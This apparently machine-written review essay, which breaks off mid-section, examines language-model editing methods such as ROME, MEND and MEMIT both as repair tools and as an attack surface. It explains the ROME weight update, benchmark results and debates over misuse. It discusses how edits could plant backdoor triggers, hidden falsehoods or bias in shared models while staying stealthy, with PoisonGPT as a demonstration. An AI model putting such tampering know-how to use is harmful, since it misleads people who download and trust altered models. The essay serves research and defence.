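# Model editing as a safety tool and as an attack surface in the review literature

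## How model editing works and why it can repair or harm

Model editing changes what a trained language model outputs about a chosen fact or behaviour, without retraining the model. A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. It stores what it has learned about the world in its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. These numbers stay fixed after training, so the model's answers can become outdated when a government changes or a footballer moves clubs. Retraining is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to change one answer and leave the rest alone. Many of them call this knowledge editing. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to a 2020 paper by Sinitsin and colleagues, who wanted to correct a network's mistake on a single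 example while preserving its behaviour elsewhere.

Model editing is a dual-use technique. A developer can edit a model to stop it from producing toxic text, and someone else can use the same procedure to make that model repeat a falsehood. The procedure works for both purposes because of how researchers define an edit and measure its success.

### What counts as an edit

The literature usually writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, (s, r, o). An edit swaps the object and keeps the rest: (s, r, o) becomes (s, r, o*). Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, take the presidency of the United States as their example, with "Trump" as the old object and "Biden" as the new one. People can ask for the same fact in many wordings, and all the prompts that ask for it make up the scope of the edit. The goal has one part for prompts inside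 the scope and one for prompts outside it:

minimise the average of L(f*(x), y*) over prompts x inside the scope, subject to f*(x) = f(x) for every x outside it.

Here f is the original model, f* is the edited model, y* is the new answer, and L measures the gap between the edited model's output and y*.

Three metrics follow from this goal. Efficacy measures whether the edited model gives the new output on the edited prompt. Generality measures whether it also gives the new output on rephrased and related prompts, such as a question about the American head of government. Locality measures whether outputs on unrelated prompts stay the same, so the edit should not change the model's answer about the prime minister of the United Kingdom. The names vary across papers. Mazzia and colleagues call efficacy "reliability", and others call locality "specificity" or generality "paraphrase".

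Locality is the hardest of the three to measure. Wang and colleagues point out that the prompts outside an edit's scope are practically endless. Evaluators therefore test only a limited set, and the locality score depends on which prompts they choose.

### Three families of methods

One family of methods leaves the model's weights unchanged and keeps the new facts in an external memory. SERAC stores edits in a cache and adds a classifier that decides whether a prompt falls within the scope of any stored edit. If it does, a second model answers using the relevant edit; otherwise the original model answers. IKE puts the new fact into the prompt, together with a few demonstrations of how to use it. GRACE attaches a dictionary to one layer of the model. The dictionary's keys are cached internal states, and its values are vectors that decode into the wanted output. Because the original weights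 never change, these methods disturb other knowledge very little. Wang and colleagues identify storage as the drawback, since the memory grows with the number of edits.

Methods in the second family, such as KE and MEND, train a separate, smaller network to edit the model. Ordinary training computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight should move to make an answer more likely, and takes steps along it. The editor network instead converts the gradient into a better-behaved weight change. Wang and colleagues write the new weights as φ + H(∇L), where φ is the old weights, ∇L is the gradient and H is the editor network. MEND first breaks the gradient into low-rank pieces, which keeps H small enough for use on large models. The editor must be trained before it can make its first edit.

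Locate-and-edit methods look for the weights tied to a fact and change them directly. The best known is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) presented in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It inserts one fact at a time by changing one matrix in one layer. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

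Other authors classify editing methods differently. Wang and colleagues group editor networks with constrained forms of fine-tuning, while Mazzia and colleagues divide methods into four families. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods by analogy with phases of human learning.

Fine-tuning, the usual way to adapt a model, continues training on new data. It can insert a fact, but in its plain form it does nothing to preserve the model's other answers. Meng and colleagues tested it as a baseline on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, training a single layer on one new fact at a time. The new answer became more probable than the old one in every case. On questions about neighbouring subjects, however, the share of cases in which the right answer was more probable than the newly trained one fell from 83.0 to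 10.3 per cent. Model editing aims to change the fact while preserving those other answers.

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data, whereas model editing targets a specific fact and usually replaces it with another. Zhang and colleagues therefore classify unlearning as a technique that only removes abilities, and editing as one that can add or remove them. The two overlap, however, since their own benchmark for editing includes erasing knowledge.

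### The ROME update

ROME shows most clearly what an edit does inside a model. Most language models are transformers, which pass each word or word fragment (a token) through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Meng and colleagues investigated which of these parts supply a fact.

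Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal states. They then added random noise to the subject's tokens, so that the model no longer gave the right answer, and reran the noisy prompt, restoring one clean state at a time. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the subject's last token, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward parts contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. The researchers concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve the model's stored facts about a subject.

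That account of storage is disputed. Zhang and colleagues found that such tracing tends to pick out regions tied to the entity rather than the whole fact. They also report other researchers' view that these neurons do not "store" facts in any conventional sense. Tracing is optional at edit time. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, skips it and applies ROME to a default layer.

The edit itself rests on an old idea, which *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) also uses to carry ROME over to Mamba, a language model of another design. Any matrix can act as a memory that turns keys into values. ROME treats the second weight matrix of a feed-forward part in this way, and assumes that it already maps a large set of keys K to their values V with the least possible squared error. To add a fact, ROME looks for the matrix that keeps this error as small as it can while mapping one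 new key exactly to one new value. The solution is the old matrix plus a correction:

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

- W is the matrix before the edit and W' the matrix after it.
- k* is the key, a vector that represents the subject. ROME runs the subject's name through the model behind about 50 short random openings, reads the input to W at the name's last token, and takes the average.
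- v* is the value, the output that W should give for that key. ROME finds it by gradient descent, searching for a vector that makes the model predict the new object o*. A second term in the search penalises changes in how the model completes "[subject] is a", so that the Space Needle can move to Paris without ceasing to be a tower.
- C is KKᵀ, a summary of which directions the model's keys usually take. Meng and colleagues estimate it once from a sample of Wikipedia text.
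- Λ is a column vector that points from the present output Wk* to the wanted output v*. Its denominator is a single number that sets the scale.
- The raised T turns a column into a row, and the raised −1 marks the inverse of a matrix.

The method gets its name because a column times a row gives a matrix of rank one. Multiplying W' by k* cancels the denominator and leaves Wk* + (v* − Wk*), which equals v*, the vector that encodes the new fact.

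A small example shows how an edit can affect other keys. Let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so that every key maps to itself before the edit. Let k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1). Then Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and W' has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The edited key (1, 0) now maps to (0, 1), as intended, and the key (0, 1) still maps to itself. But the edit also changes the output for the key (0.6, 0.8), which was not its target, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4).

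W' changes the output for any key k by Λ multiplied by (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, which measures how much k overlaps with k*. The overlap is 1 for the edited key, 0 for a key at right angles to it, and 0.6 for the key in between. Generality and locality both depend on this overlap. A rephrased question about the same subject produces a key close to k*, so the edit carries over. A different subject with a similar key also gets part of the change.

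The matrix C reduces the problem by steering the change away from directions that many keys share. Suppose that k* = (1, 1). If C is the identity, the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) each receive half of the change. If most keys lie along the first axis, so that C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, then (1, 0) receives a tenth of the change and (0, 1) nine tenths. This protects the average key in the Wikipedia sample, but not necessarily any particular neighbour. Real layers have far more than two dimensions, which leaves more room for keys that barely overlap. A small shift inside one layer also need not alter the model's final answer.

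Researchers therefore have to measure how much an edit affects other facts in practice. Meng and colleagues tested several editing methods on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 single edits. They measured efficacy on the original prompts and generality on rephrased ones, counting how often the edited model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one. For locality, they used prompts about nearby subjects, for which the old object is true, and counted how often it remained more probable than the new one.

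| Editor | Efficacy (%) | Generality (%) | Locality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| KE | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME scored 2.7 points lower on locality than the unedited model, while the other editors lost much more on either locality or generality. However, ROME's edits do not generalize to the same fact stated in reverse, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" require separate edits.

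### Truth and benefit are not in the objective

ROME's procedure contains a term that makes o* likely, a term that protects the subject's general character, and a matrix that protects other memories. No term depends on whether o* is true or whether outputting it benefits anyone. The general definitions of model editing are just as neutral. For Mazzia and colleagues, any pair of input and output can be an edit if the model does not already give that output for that input. Wang and colleagues mention "correct answers" in their prose, but in their formula y* is whatever the editor chooses. The edited content need not be a fact either. *CounterMoral* uses ROME to edit moral judgements, taking the key from the phrase that names an action.

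The edits behind the table above come from CounterFact, the standard benchmark for editors, which Meng and colleagues built with 21,919 records. Every edit in it is false. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) describes the new output as "always a false target". Meng and colleagues chose false targets because earlier benchmarks often used target outputs that the model was already likely to produce, so success on them proved little. A false object starts with a low probability and has to overtake the true one. Wang and colleagues list thirteen works that use CounterFact. In all of them, a high score means that an editor can insert a falsehood that survives rephrasing and leaves the neighbouring facts intact.

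In one published example, Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to state the falsehood that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The edited model then wrote that Curie collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine, though neither detail was in the edit. When asked about another physicist, Robert Millikan, the model still said he worked in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

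An edit meant to be useful can also introduce an error without being detected. To illustrate question answering as an application, Wang and colleagues change a model's answer for the capital of Kazakhstan from Astana to Nur-Sultan. The city took the name Nur-Sultan in March 2019, but President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed a decree restoring the name Astana on 17 September 2022, according to The Astana Times' *President Tokayev Signs Decree Limiting Presidential Term*. The newspaper reports that the change took effect at once, while RFE/RL's *Kazakh President's Decree On Renaming Capital Comes Into Force* dates it to 19 September, once state media had published the text. Making this edit in 2023, when the survey came out, would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one and still counted as a success on efficacy, generality and locality. The slip is small, but it shows that whoever makes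 an edit has to ensure that it is true.

### What locality means to a repairer and to an attacker

An edit that scores high on locality has few side effects. This is useful for repairing a model, but it also helps an attacker hide a harmful edit, because users have no reason to suspect a model that behaves as before on every other question. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the safety risks of editing, list stealth among the qualities that make the technique attractive to malicious actors, along with its low computing requirements, wide availability and good performance. Meng and colleagues had already warned in the ROME paper that direct editing could add "malicious misinformation, bias, or other adversarial data" to a model.

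Their results also show that a casual check would reveal little. On zsRE, an older question-answering benchmark, they measured locality with facts drawn at random. The unedited GPT-2 XL answered 24.2 per cent of these correctly, and after editing the figure stayed between 23.2 and 24.9 per cent for every method they tried, including plain fine-tuning, which did heavy damage to neighbouring facts on CounterFact. Damage shows up close to the edit, so a person who does not know which fact was edited does not know where to look. Human readers may notice a little more than automatic metrics, which missed a loss of fluency that fifteen volunteers identified when they found text from ROME-edited models somewhat less fluent than text from models with constrained fine-tuning.

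A malicious edit is meant to plant false, biased or harmful behaviour in a model that others will use. It can be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In ROME's terms, the trigger would supply the key k* and the unwanted output would determine the value v*. High locality then means that the model behaves normally whenever the trigger is absent, which is close to what makes a backdoor effective. Experiments are needed to establish how well such attacks work and how well edits remove toxic behaviour.

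Despite this symmetry, repairs need more from model editing than attacks do. Someone who wants a model to stop giving dangerous advice needs wide generality to cover all the ways users might ask for it, while an attacker who picks the trigger needs almost none. Repairs also tend to involve many edits, and small losses of locality add up. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) tested edited models on ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic language, and TruthfulQA, which tests for false answers, and found that with most methods even a few dozen edits could weaken a model's safety. An attacker planting a single falsehood would make far fewer edits than that.

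Defenders and attackers both need access to a model's weights, at least for ROME and related methods, which read the model's internal states and overwrite one of its matrices. The company that trained the model has this access. If the model is open-weight, everyone else does too, because anyone can download its parameters, change them and share the altered model. Youssef and colleagues point out that people can upload and download such models without any verification.

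## The arguments for a repair tool and for an overlooked risk

Researchers who build editing methods usually justify them as a way to fix faults in a model already in use that takes little compute. Youssef and colleagues argue that the same methods pose serious safety risks that the field has largely overlooked. Both claims can be true. The disagreement is over how much attention misuse deserves, and therefore what a fair review of model editing would contain.

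### The case for repair

In *Editable Neural Networks* (2020), Sinitsin and colleagues called the efficient correction of a network's mistakes "a highly important task for deep learning practitioners". In *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), Mitchell, Lin and colleagues presented MEND as a way to patch models after release, arguing that even with better training, developers cannot find every fault beforehand.

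Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) report in *Aging with GRACE* that training LLaMA, a language model from Meta, took 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors, cost more than $2.4 million and emitted over 1,000 tons of carbon dioxide. No developer can repeat that whenever a model produces hate speech or the world changes, so Hartvigsen and colleagues recommend editing for "spot-fixes between bigger retraining efforts". The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of editing, because a developer with one wrong answer to fix would continue training for a short while rather than start again. Hartvigsen and colleagues say that frequent fine-tuning is also too expensive for most practitioners, but they give no figure for it.

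Short fine-tuning also tends to change other outputs. Mitchell and colleagues gave GPT-J single passages from Wikipedia, each with a chosen ten-token continuation, and tested whether the model produced that continuation for the full passage and shortened versions of it. Fine-tuning on the one example succeeded in 80 per cent of cases and MEND in 88 per cent. The methods differed more in how much they damaged other text. Fine-tuning raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.125, while MEND raised it by 0.031. On question answering with T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, the two methods performed almost equally well. Fine-tuning succeeded in 87 per cent of cases and MEND in 89 per cent, and neither noticeably reduced the model's accuracy.

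Mitchell and colleagues also suggested that editors could make toxic output rarer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, tried this with a method called DINM, which needs one harmful prompt with a safe and an unsafe response to it. On variations of that prompt and other harmful requests, the average share of safe responses rose from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent for LLaMA2-7B-Chat and from 47.3 to 96.8 per cent for Mistral-7B. The edit also lowered Mistral's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 51.2 to 47.5 per cent. The result is still among the strongest evidence for editing as a repair tool, because a single example changed so much.

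Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, observe that vendors typically release major versions once or twice a year, which leaves customers with known safety faults in the meantime. They train a prefix of 50 artificial tokens that steers the old model towards the behaviour of a safer one without changing its weights. The customer places this prefix before every input. For Llama-2-7B, it adds only 0.003 per cent to the number of parameters. To train the prefix, a vendor needs a safer model to imitate, whereas an edit needs only the desired answer. But the argument from cost and speed supports any quick, inexpensive patch, so the case for editing also depends on how well it works compared with the alternatives.

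### Misuse as a problem of access to weights

Developers of editing methods have acknowledged the risk of misuse. Mitchell and colleagues wrote in their ethics statement that a model's maintainers could use editing to add backdoors, and that dual use "is a risk for many machine learning technologies". *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, warns that a malicious actor could insert false or damaging information. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* includes a similar note about misinformation and bias. *Edit at your own risk* (2023), a study of how robust edited models are to shifts in their inputs, says that editing, like "any model update technique", can be abused, for example to insert backdoor triggers.

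A stronger argument is that anyone who can overwrite a model's weights, as ROME requires, can also do harm in other ways. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) treats all of these as one type of threat, model modification, which includes flipped bits, hijacked files, inserted modules and fine-tuning that removes a model's guardrails.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that open-weight models carry extra risks because malicious actors can fine-tune them for harmful purposes, remove protective code or undo earlier safety training. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites analyses that found numerous open-weight models already fine-tuned for harmful tasks or with safeguards disabled. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) mentions weight editing only as one way, alongside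 fine-tuning and changes at run time, to strip out the labels that mark text as AI-generated.

These works support the conclusion, though none of them draws it, that misuse depends on who can change a model's weights, and that editing is one of several ways to change them. If so, a survey of editing methods may reasonably leave misuse to the security literature. That is also an inference, but it is the best available defence of a survey that says little about attacks.

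The argument has two gaps. First, an attacker may not need access to the weights. IKE makes its edits through the prompt, and Youssef and colleagues point out that an attacker could slip such an edit into a user's prompt on its way to a remote model. Some companies also let customers fine-tune proprietary models through an online interface without giving them the weights. Second, tools that need the same access can differ in what they make easy. *DynEdit* (2026), which presents a method for long sequences of edits, includes the admission that better editing "could potentially lower the cost of such manipulations".

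The larger gap is that a person who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model usually wants to use the stripped model and has no reason to hide the change, whereas a malicious edit, as Youssef and colleagues describe it, deceives someone else who downloads the model and trusts it. There is plenty of evidence that people remove safeguards by fine-tuning, but it reveals little about how often anyone plants hidden falsehoods or which tool they would choose.

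### The case for an overlooked risk

Youssef and colleagues published their position paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in July 2025. They argue that editing methods suit attackers, that researchers have already shown malicious uses, that model-sharing platforms do not verify updates, and that few people are aware of the problem.

On the first point, they name four properties: editing is accessible, takes little compute, works well and is stealthy. Open-source libraries such as EasyEdit let people with little programming experience apply an editor by writing a few pairs of facts. Changing ten facts in LLaMA-7B takes less than 7 seconds with MEND, once its editor network has been trained, and almost 170 seconds with MEMIT. ROME reaches 99.8 per cent efficacy and 88.1 per cent generality for GPT-2 XL on zsRE.

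Stealth matters most to the argument, but the word is used for two different claims. In the paper, it means that an edit leaves unrelated knowledge and general abilities intact. In their lay summary, Youssef and colleagues call the methods "difficult to detect", which is a claim about what defenders can do. An edit could have no side effects and still be detectable from the model's internal states. The paper cites classifiers that tell edited facts from unedited ones, especially after locate-and-edit methods. High locality is therefore evidence that an edit has few side effects, but it doesn't show that the edit is hard to detect.

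To show that malicious use is possible, Youssef and colleagues cite studies in which researchers used model editing to plant backdoors, inject bias, break safety training and spread misinformation. One of them, *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, frames editing as a new type of safety threat. Youssef and colleagues illustrate the stakes with a hypothetical bank that uses a language model to decide on loans, where an attacker's application always succeeds because it contains the right trigger. The studies show that such attacks are feasible, but they don't establish that anyone carries them out.

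The argument about platforms has firmer support from outside the paper. Youssef and colleagues describe an actor who offers a model on a sharing site such as Hugging Face, the main one, as better at summarising news articles. The model may be better at this and still contain edits that favour one political view, because nobody checks that the claimed training accounts for all the changes. OWASP, a non-profit that advises software developers, also says in *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, part of its list of security risks, that published models carry no strong assurance of their origin. It names ROME as a technique for tampering with them.

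OWASP also cites a case outside the laboratory. According to SC Media's *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown*, researchers at the firm Mithril Security altered GPT-J to give false historical facts and uploaded it to Hugging Face as PoisonGPT. The model passed benchmarks and behaved normally on most prompts. PoisonGPT shows that a tampered model could get onto the platform, though researchers uploaded it as a demonstration.

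Yet the same evidence also supports the argument from access to weights. OWASP lists ROME among many routes to a compromised model, including poisoned datasets, hijacked supplier accounts, and adapters, which are small add-on modules that change a model's behaviour. In one of its scenarios, an attacker fine-tunes a model to score well on safety benchmarks while responding to hidden triggers. To address the weakness of the platforms, Youssef and colleagues propose that platforms verify whether a published model results from the training its publisher claims. The check would cover fine-tuning and adapters as well as edits.

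Writing in early 2025, Youssef and colleagues argued that users and institutions pay too little attention to the risk of someone deliberately altering a model. They wrote that users find the fluent text of language models credible, and that users who notice an error are likely to blame poor performance rather than sabotage. They noted that Australia and Japan had no specific AI law, and that most existing rules dealt with training and its data. They also faulted Anthropic and the British AI Safety Institute for concentrating on the risks inherent in models. They found one exception, Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires measures against deliberate alteration of a model.

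"Overlooked" is too strong a word for some groups. The 2025 edition of OWASP's list names ROME, and papers on editing methods have included warnings about misuse since at least 2021. But most of those warnings are a few sentences at the end of a paper about something else. A recent example is the short appendix on risks in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), which calls for verification, monitoring and oversight when people deploy editing systems. SC Media remarks that the industry "barely blinked" at PoisonGPT. Sustained study of the danger and action against it seem scarcer than knowledge that it exists. Youssef and colleagues do not count how often surveys of model editing discuss misuse, so their paper leaves open whether the review literature shares the neglect.

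### Is editing a better weapon than fine-tuning?

Youssef and colleagues answer the view that fine-tuning could do the same harm, but in a table rather than in their discussion of objections. The table compares editing with parameter-efficient fine-tuning techniques, which adapt a model by training only a small number of parameters. LoRA adds small trainable matrices to the model, a soft prompt is a trained prefix like the one Arif and colleagues use, and BitFit trains only the model's bias terms. The rows below are a selection.

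| Method | Type | Examples needed to change one fact | Parameters added (%) | Original parameters changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Thousands | 0 | 100 |
| LoRA | Parameter-efficient | Hundreds | About 1 | 0 |
| Soft prompt | Parameter-efficient | Hundreds | At most 0.01 | 0 |
| BitFit | Parameter-efficient | Hundreds | 0 | About 0.01 |
| MEND | Editing | 1 | 0 | At most 4 |
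| IKE | Editing | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| ROME | Editing | 1 | 0 | At most 1 |
| MEMIT | Editing | 1 | 0 | At most 3.4 |

They conclude that editing needs far less data, does not slow the model down, and changes so few parameters that an edit is hard to detect or trace.

The numbers only partly support this claim. BitFit changes a far smaller share of the parameters than the upper bound for ROME, so changing few parameters is not unique to editing. The difference in the number of examples is also misleading. People usually train parameter-efficient methods on hundreds of examples or more because they are teaching the model a whole task, but fine-tuning can change a single fact with one example. Mitchell and colleagues did this in their experiments on GPT-J and T5-XXL, as did Meng and colleagues in their fine-tuning baseline.

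Model editing and fine-tuning overlap. DINM, which Youssef and colleagues class as a locate-and-edit method, selects one layer and adjusts a matrix in it by gradient descent, as fine-tuning does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared DINM with several methods, and it outperformed both MEND and a restricted form of fine-tuning that also learned from one example. The fine-tuning baseline produced a higher percentage of safe responses than MEND on LLaMA2-7B-Chat (74.0 against 62.5) but a lower one on Mistral-7B (57.4 against 66.1).

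Editing keeps one advantage over fine-tuning, its precision on neighbouring facts. It is less clear whether an attacker needs that precision, since the random questions that Meng and colleagues asked did not expose the damage from plain fine-tuning either. The table does not report a fair test, which would compare an editor with a well-tuned form of fine-tuning using the same falsehood, the same single example and the same inspection afterwards.

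### Who would be harmed

Youssef and colleagues also rate four groups by how exposed they are to malicious editing. Creators build models from scratch, and fine-tuners adapt them to a field. Direct users run open-weight models themselves or use them through an interface, while indirect users encounter only the output, for example in a news article or software.

| Group | Vulnerability | Likelihood of attack | Impact |
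|---|---|---|---|
| Creators | Low | High | High |
| Fine-tuners | Low | High | Medium |
| Direct users | Medium | High | Medium |
| Indirect users | High | High | Medium |

These ratings are all judgements. The table gives a short rationale for each group, such as creators' advanced skills or indirect users' lack of information about where a text came from, but no scale, survey of users or count of attacks. The order of vulnerability is plausible because it follows from who can inspect a model. The likelihood column is less useful because every entry is "high", which does not help anyone decide whom to protect first.

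The high impact for creators rests partly on a doubtful claim by Youssef and colleagues that a malicious change to an open-weight model such as LLaMA 3 would affect the millions of people who use it. An attacker who edits a downloaded copy leaves the original unchanged, so the harm reaches only people who use the altered copy or read its output, unless the attacker can replace the file at its source. An employee of the creator might be able to do that, as Youssef and colleagues acknowledge, and so might someone who takes over the creator's account on a sharing platform.

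### The objections that Youssef and colleagues consider

Youssef and colleagues address the objection that editing might be a poor method of attack because it can ruin the model. They report that some single edits with ROME make a model collapse, and that long sequences of edits with ROME or MEMIT make it forget earlier edits and eventually fail. They reply that researchers have since fixed the collapses with small changes to ROME, and that most of the damage appears with locate-and-edit methods, while other methods seem to be free of it.

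The second half of that reply is too optimistic. Hartvigsen and colleagues made 1,392 successive corrections to a version of GPT-2 XL and then measured its perplexity on ordinary web text. Perplexity rose from 16.0 to 30.3 with ROME, but to 1,369.8 with MEND, which is not a locate-and-edit method. Only GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate codebook, left perplexity no worse than before, at 15.8.

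A simpler and better reply for the risk position is that an attacker can test an edited model before uploading it and discard any copy that has collapsed. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* concludes that existing methods are "impractical in the production environment". That conclusion therefore weakens the case for editing as a repair tool more than the case that it is a risk.

Another objection is that few people use open-weight models. Most of the public relies on proprietary services such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose developers control the weights. Youssef and colleagues answer that journalists and organisations with strict privacy needs prefer models they can run themselves, and that a journalist's errors reach many readers. They add that a developer's employee could tamper with a proprietary model. Both points show how harm could spread, but the reply contains no usage figures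 to show how much to expect. Even the total number of open-weight users would not be enough, because the harm depends on how many people download altered copies from unknown publishers and how often they rely on the answers without checking them.

Critics might also say that the risks are not new, since unedited models already show bias, produce misinformation and may contain backdoors. Youssef and colleagues concede that editing is not the only source of these harms, but reply that edits can be more targeted and more severe. They add that many methods for finding bias and misinformation look for systematic patterns, which an edited model may not show.

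This reply conflicts with evidence cited earlier in the paper. Editing a single biased sentence into a model raised bias in its general outputs, and a gender-biased sentence in LLaMA 3 increased bias in most other categories. The paper also cites work in which one unethical edit led to more unethical responses on unrelated topics. A systematic test could find changes that broad. The reply is stronger for a single false fact or a backdoor, where the model behaves normally on almost every input. Even there, it remains a conjecture until someone runs the existing detection methods on models with such edits.

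None of the three objections is quite the same as the argument from access to weights. The claim that the risks are not new rests on comparing an edited model with an unedited one, whereas the access argument rests on comparing editing with the other tools an attacker could use. Any answer to the access argument has to come from the comparison with fine-tuning, which is suggestive at best.

The position paper has received little published response so far. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) cites it and develops its subject further. No published rebuttal has surfaced yet, but the position paper has been out for little more than a year, and the lack of a rebuttal is only weak evidence of agreement.

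### Where the positions part

The two sides agree on more than their emphasis suggests. Researchers who develop editing methods admit that people could misuse the methods, and Youssef and colleagues accept that editing has good uses, such as removing sensitive data from a model. They still disagree on four questions of fact and judgement.

- **Does repair work?** The case for repair needs edits that hold against new wordings and new attacks, that a developer can add to for months, and that leave the model's other abilities alone. One edit with DINM achieved a great deal at some cost to general knowledge. Results for many edits at once are less encouraging: when Mitchell and colleagues used MEND to apply 125 edits together to a small question-answering model, the success rate fell to 67 per cent, from 98 per cent for a single edit.
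- **Do malicious edits work and stay hidden?** That someone can plant a falsehood is common ground. The dispute is over how long it survives once others fine-tune the model, how normal the model looks to a user who has reason to be suspicious, and whether editing does the job better than fine-tuning. If it does not, the access argument gains a good deal of force.
- **Can defenders find the edits?** Precision helps an attacker much less if a scan of the weights exposes the change. Reliable checks on a model's origin would matter even more, because they would catch tampering by any method, although a signature on a file proves only who published it and not what they did to it beforehand.
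- **Do reviews report all this in proportion?** The answer depends partly on the other three. If editing gives attackers little that fine-tuning does not, a survey of methods can deal with misuse in a paragraph and refer readers to work on security. If it gives them a cheaper and quieter weapon, a survey that presents editing as maintenance leaves out something its readers need. Safety repair calls for the same scrutiny, since a survey can also promise more from detoxification than the experiments support.

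## What surveys of model editing say about each use

Three broad surveys of model editing differ in how much space they give to safety repair and to misuse. Wang and colleagues present editing mainly as a way to keep facts current. Mazzia and colleagues give misuse almost three times as many words as safety repair in their concluding chapter. Zhang and colleagues, in their discussion of trustworthy AI, spend about 1,070 words on repair and 18 on attack. All three groups mention harmful editing, but they don't report in these passages how well any attack worked.

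### What even weighting could mean

A survey could give repair and misuse equal space. This standard is easy to check and suits a technique that works the same way for both purposes, but it ignores how much research there is on each. For example, if 30 studies tested repairs and two tested attacks, a survey with 1,000 words for both would have to cover the 30 repair studies in 500 words and spend the other 500 on the two attack studies.

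A survey could instead divide its space in proportion to the evidence on each use. In the same example, repair would get about 940 words and attacks about 60. This suits a review, which is meant to report research. But the number of studies is a poor guide to their strength, since one careful experiment on ten models can establish more than several small demonstrations. The standard also works badly for new attacks, because few people have tested them when they are first described. A survey that strictly followed the evidence would therefore say very little about a new attack at the time when a warning would be most useful.

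Another option is to weigh each use by the harm at stake. The usual measure is expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A one-in-a-hundred chance that an edited model misleads a million readers counts the same as the certainty that it misleads 10,000. By this standard, a survey might discuss a rare attack with wide effects at length even if only a couple of studies covered it. But it would also have to count the harm that repairs prevent, because people who never hear of a working fix go on using a faulty model. Nobody has the figures for either side, and the ratings by Youssef and colleagues are judgements.

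The most workable standard for a survey of methods is to give each use space in proportion to the evidence, because readers can check this against the studies it cites. Authors who explain how to edit a model should also spend a paragraph on who could misuse the technique and what protects the people at risk, even if researchers have published few attacks.

### Six questions to ask of a survey

Word counts alone would reward padding, so a fair comparison needs several measures:

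- Does each use appear in the body of the survey or only in its closing remarks?
- How many words does it get?
- How many studies do the authors cite for it?
- Do they report results?
- Do they describe an attacker, including the attacker's aims and access to the model?
- Do they discuss defences?

In the table below, safety repair means edits that reduce toxic output, bias or leaks of private data. Updating an outdated fact is ordinary maintenance and does not count. Misuse means editing a model to cause harm. A study counts under either use only if researchers changed a model for that purpose, so a dataset of toxic prompts is not a study of repair. The word counts exclude headings and citation numbers. The figures for Wang and colleagues cover their whole survey except passing clauses and descriptions of datasets. Those for Mazzia and colleagues cover the concluding chapter, and those for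 Zhang and colleagues cover the passage on trustworthy AI in their chapter on applications.

| Question | Wang and colleagues | Mazzia and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is safety repair? | Two sentences on methods, one paragraph under future directions | One bullet under future directions | Chapter on applications |
| Words on safety repair | About 210 | About 50 | About 1,070 |
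| Studies of safety repair | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Results of safety repair | None | None | In words, without figures |
| Where is misuse? | One paragraph under future directions | One paragraph in the closing remarks | One sentence in the discussion of toxicity |
| Words on misuse | About 140 | About 140 | 18 |
| Studies of attacks by editing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Results of attacks | None | None | None |
| Description of an attacker | None | "Malicious actors", without further detail | None |
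| Defences against misuse | Editors that recognise unwanted inputs | Verification of edits, audits, certification, security measures and ethical guidelines | None |

### Editing as a way to keep facts current

Wang and colleagues devote their chapter on applications to question answering, fact-checking and text generation, which together take about 850 words. The worked examples all concern supposedly outdated information. One edit replaces Kipchoge with Kiptum as the holder of the men's marathon record. Another moves the basketball player Jordan Poole from the Warriors to the Wizards.

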